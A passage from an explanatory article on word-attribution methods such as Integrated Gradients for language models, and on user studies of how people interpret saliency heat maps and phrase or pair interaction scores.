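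The appendix defines the term differently, as the total size of all second derivatives in token i's rows of H. This includes the blocks that link tokens, and it gives both words in f a value of 3 and both words in g a value of 0. It would show that "not" interacts with something, but not with which word or in which direction, because it adds up absolute values over all tokens. The appendix also derives an approximate version of completeness for HETA by assuming that the blocks linking different tokens are negligible, but phrases like "not bad" violate this assumption.

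The KL part responds to interactions, because masking "not" removes its joint effect with "bad". As in Sequential IG, each word's value can reflect the whole interaction. KL divergence is never negative, so it also doesn't show whether the word made the predicted token more or less likely.

### Models trained on masked text

The baseline problem is less severe for diffusion language models. A common type starts from a row of mask tokens and replaces them with words over several steps. It is trained on texts with varying shares of their tokens masked, so a masked prompt resembles its training inputs.

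With such a baseline, the sum of the IG scores has a clear meaning. It is the change in output when the prompt replaces the masks. This supports interpreting the scores as shares of a prompt's effect, as *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* does. For a left-to-right model with a baseline of zeros, the sum is instead the difference from an input the model never learned to handle.

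Mask training weakens the objection to the path's starting point, but objections to the intermediate points still apply. The model was trained on texts with 30% of their tokens masked, but not on texts in which every embedding is 30% of the way from the mask to its word.

The same training also makes interactions easier to measure without IG. Isolating the interaction in "not bad" takes four runs, with each word either present or masked, and the model has learned to process all of these inputs.

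## What people take from highlighted words

Most people who use IG on text see its scores in a heat map that colours each word by its score. What they learn about the model depends on both the scores and how they read the colours.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read highlighted words. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences with the words in shades of red, and told them that the colours came from a sentiment classifier. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The scores behind the colours were random and unrelated to the words. Someone who read only the colours would give "terrible" and "the" the same rating if they were equally red.

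Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again with random scores. In a third study, 60 new participants saw real IG scores from an English sentiment classifier. The table lists which properties had a statistically significant effect on the ratings:

| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
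| Colour intensity | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank of the word's colour within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How far into the session the sentence came | yes | yes | no |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters, grammatical role, position in sentence | no | yes | no |

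Colour mattered far more than anything else. In the first study, its F statistic was 729, compared with 4.4 for colour rank, 4.2 for word length and about 2 or less for the rest. The F statistic grows with the strength of the evidence for an effect, but it does not convert into points on the rating scale, so it is hard to judge how much the distortions matter in practice. The IG column is based on less data, about 3,000 ratings of ordinary heat maps against more than 7,000 in the first study, so a "no" in that column may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect.

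In the first study, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind a longer word. If so, heat maps tend to understate short words like "not" and "no", which often matter through their interactions. Schuff and colleagues did not analyse negations separately.

People use the colours to rank words against each other instead of reading each colour as an amount. They lose much of what completeness provides, since few readers could estimate scores from shades of red and add them up. Shades of a single colour also can't show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

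Some participants let their own opinion of what should matter influence their ratings. One rated a full stop 3 despite its red colour, because they saw no reason for it to be important. Replacing the colours with a bar chart removed the effect of word length, but not that of colour rank.

### Neighbouring colours

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked whether the colour of one word changes how people read the word next to it. They used the same task, with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a model that supposedly separated facts from non-facts. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real model. None of the scores came from IG. They counted two adjacent words as a phrase if the words belonged together grammatically and often occurred together in a large corpus,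 as in "ice hockey".

With random scores, a word of medium colour seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and belonged to the same phrase. In "New York", for example, a dark "New" would make "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark neighbour made the word seem less important. The table gives the F statistic for each kind of neighbour, with its p-value in brackets:

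| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | 0.51 (0.038) | 0.00 (0.49) |
| Left, not in a phrase | 1.50 (0.002) | 0.00 (0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | 0.00 (0.578) | 1.09 (0.01) |
| Right, not in a phrase | 0.47 (0.049) | 0.20 (0.06) |

No kind of neighbour had a significant effect at the 0.05 level in both experiments. Jacovi and colleagues say that the SHAP experiment confirmed the influence of direction and phrase membership, and they suspect that the results differ because the SHAP scores of nearby words depend on each other. The smaller number of participants could also explain some of the differences. There is reasonable evidence that neighbours can affect a reader, but it doesn't support a rule about which neighbour has which effect. The effects are also small compared with that of the word's own colour, which had an F of 581 with random scores and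 19 with SHAP scores.

Readers may treat adjacent coloured words as a unit and infer a joint effect that the scores do not measure. The earlier models f and g, for example, have identical heat maps for "not bad", but only f handles negation. A reader who infers from the coloured phrase that the model handles negation would be wrong about g. When two interacting words are far apart, the display does not show that they are connected.

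This extrapolates from the experiment, in which participants rated single words and were not asked about joint effects. To test it directly, researchers could show people the heat map for f or g and ask what the model would output if "not" were missing.

Readers can also infer that words have no joint effect. One participant in the study by Schuff and colleagues saw a dark "it" in "took care of it" and gave it a 7. The participant thought the word meant nothing outside the phrase, but noticed that the spaces between the words had no colour. The spaces were white only because of the design, but the participant concluded, "I have to think that AI is judging 'it' by itself".

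### Predicting what a model will do

Ratings show how people read a display, but not whether it helps them understand the model. A stricter test, called simulation, is to ask people to predict the model's output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran simulation tests with 32 students, using one model that classified film reviews and another that classified incomes from tabular data. In half of the tests, participants studied explained examples and then predicted the model's output on new ones. In the other half, they saw an input with its explanation and predicted the output on an altered version. Participants also predicted the same outputs before seeing any explanations. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so participants could not succeed by working out the true label.

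They tested five kinds of explanation, none of them IG. The closest to IG is LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text and uses its weights as word scores. On film reviews, participants answered correctly about 63% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. No other method had a clear effect on text either, but the margins are so wide that a useful gain remains possible. LIME did help on the tabular data, by 11.3 points with a margin of 8.8.

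One of the failures shows what word scores leave out. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but its output became negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, which suggested that changing them would make little difference. Participants had seen explanations from the various methods, but only 7 of their 13 answers were correct.

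The original words may have mattered jointly, or "devoid" may have lowered the output by itself. Scores for the original sentence can't show which, because they don't cover words that aren't in it, such as "devoid". IG would have the same limitation, as it did when Ye and colleagues replaced "documentary" with "romance".

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested IG itself in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Their 173 participants worked with models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. For each review, participants guessed the model's answer and then had three minutes to change that answer by editing the text, without altering the opinion of the hotel. They saw the model's confidence change as they typed. In 20 training reviews, the highlights appeared after the guess and updated during editing. Ten test reviews,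 spread among the training ones, had no highlights.

The most effective help came from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT. They used its word weights as highlights, and one group also saw a list of the 40 words with the largest weights. These are the results for BERT:

| Help during training | Correct guesses | Answers changed in training | Answers changed in the test |
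|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights of the linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and the word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

IG helped people change the model's answer while they could see the highlights. About half of their first deletions and substitutions were on the 20% of words with the highest scores. The benefit largely disappeared in the test, when the highlights were gone, and IG did not improve people's guesses of the model's answers. These results fit the way Mudrakarta and colleagues used the scores, to choose which words to change in a particular text, but they don't support the idea that looking at IG heat maps teaches people how a model behaves in general.

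Two of the results suggest that, for this task, people needed an overview of the model's vocabulary more than scores for interactions between words. Arora and colleagues also tested a logistic regression, which has no interactions because it adds up its word weights before converting the total into a probability. Showing people the exact weights still hardly changed their guesses, which were right 54.5% of the time compared with 53.1% without help. The word list that helped most with BERT also came from a model without interactions, which agreed with BERT on 88% of reviews. Interaction scores could easily matter more for negation, or for tasks that compare two texts.

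### Scores for phrases

Users have shown some support for displays that group words into phrases, but mostly by stating preferences. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people divide a prompt into segments of their choice and gives each segment one score. Ten people used it to make explanations. Four machine-learning experts then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods and preferred the human-made ones 64% of the time.

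The scores came from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing segments and rerunning the model. The choice of segments can change these values. If an output of 1 requires three words together, each word scores 1/3, but merging two of them into one segment gives that segment 1/2 instead of the 2/3 they total separately. With IG, a phrase's score is always the sum of its words' scores, because grouping doesn't change the path. Grouping IG scores therefore needs no further computation and adds no information.

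In Boyle and colleagues' main example, a user inferred more from the scores than they show. GPT-4o mini was asked whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who doesn't want raw meat, and it correctly answered "no". The user split the text into phrases, found high scores for both facts, and concluded that the model had reasoned correctly. But the answer should depend on the combination of the two facts. A model in which each fact separately pushed towards "no" could produce the same highlights, and it might also answer "no" for a customer who loves raw meat.

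People's preference for an explanation is also weak evidence that it works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausibility, whether an explanation seems coherent to people, from utility, whether it helps them achieve something. Hase and Bansal found no clear link between how highly participants rated an explanation and whether they then predicted the model's output correctly. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

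Measuring trust has the same problem, because an explanation can raise trust in a model that is wrong. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), participants ranked several displays of phrase scores, none from IG, by how much each made them want to trust the model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's decisions, even incorrect ones.

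### When more scores are harder to read

Pair scores would distinguish f from g, but their number grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A sentence of 25 tokens has 300 pairs, and a review of 100 tokens has 4,950. Colouring individual words cannot show pair scores, so the reader also needs a grid or a set of links.

People will probably struggle with interaction scores. Arora and colleagues cite a study of house-price models in which participants could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight. Eight features would have 28 pair scores on top of their individual ones. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which 100 participants were slower and less satisfied when explanations were longer and introduced more concepts. Even experts may have difficulty.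 The users who tried *FINCH* (2025), a tool for visualising interactions between features, were all experienced in machine learning, and they found the display of interaction effects the most challenging part, though the tool was not tested on text.

Adding information may also bring little benefit. One condition in Hase and Bansal's study combined four kinds of explanation. Participants gave it some of the highest ratings, but its effect on their predictions for film reviews was 3.8 points, with a margin of error of 11.1.

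The objection is strong against showing a full table of pairs, but much weaker against showing the three largest pair scores under an ordinary heat map. However, the scores in a short list no longer add up to the output, and the list can miss an effect spread over many pairs. None of these user studies compared the predictions of one group shown token scores with those of another group shown pair scores for the same text model, so the benefit of even a short list remains a guess.

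Readers who can run the model can also edit the text and see the result, as Arora and colleagues' participants did, making 7.5 edits per review on average. Checking one suspected pair takes only four runs, but nobody will check 300 pairs by hand. Pair scores could be most useful for choosing which few to test, and a program can search the full table of scores to find them.
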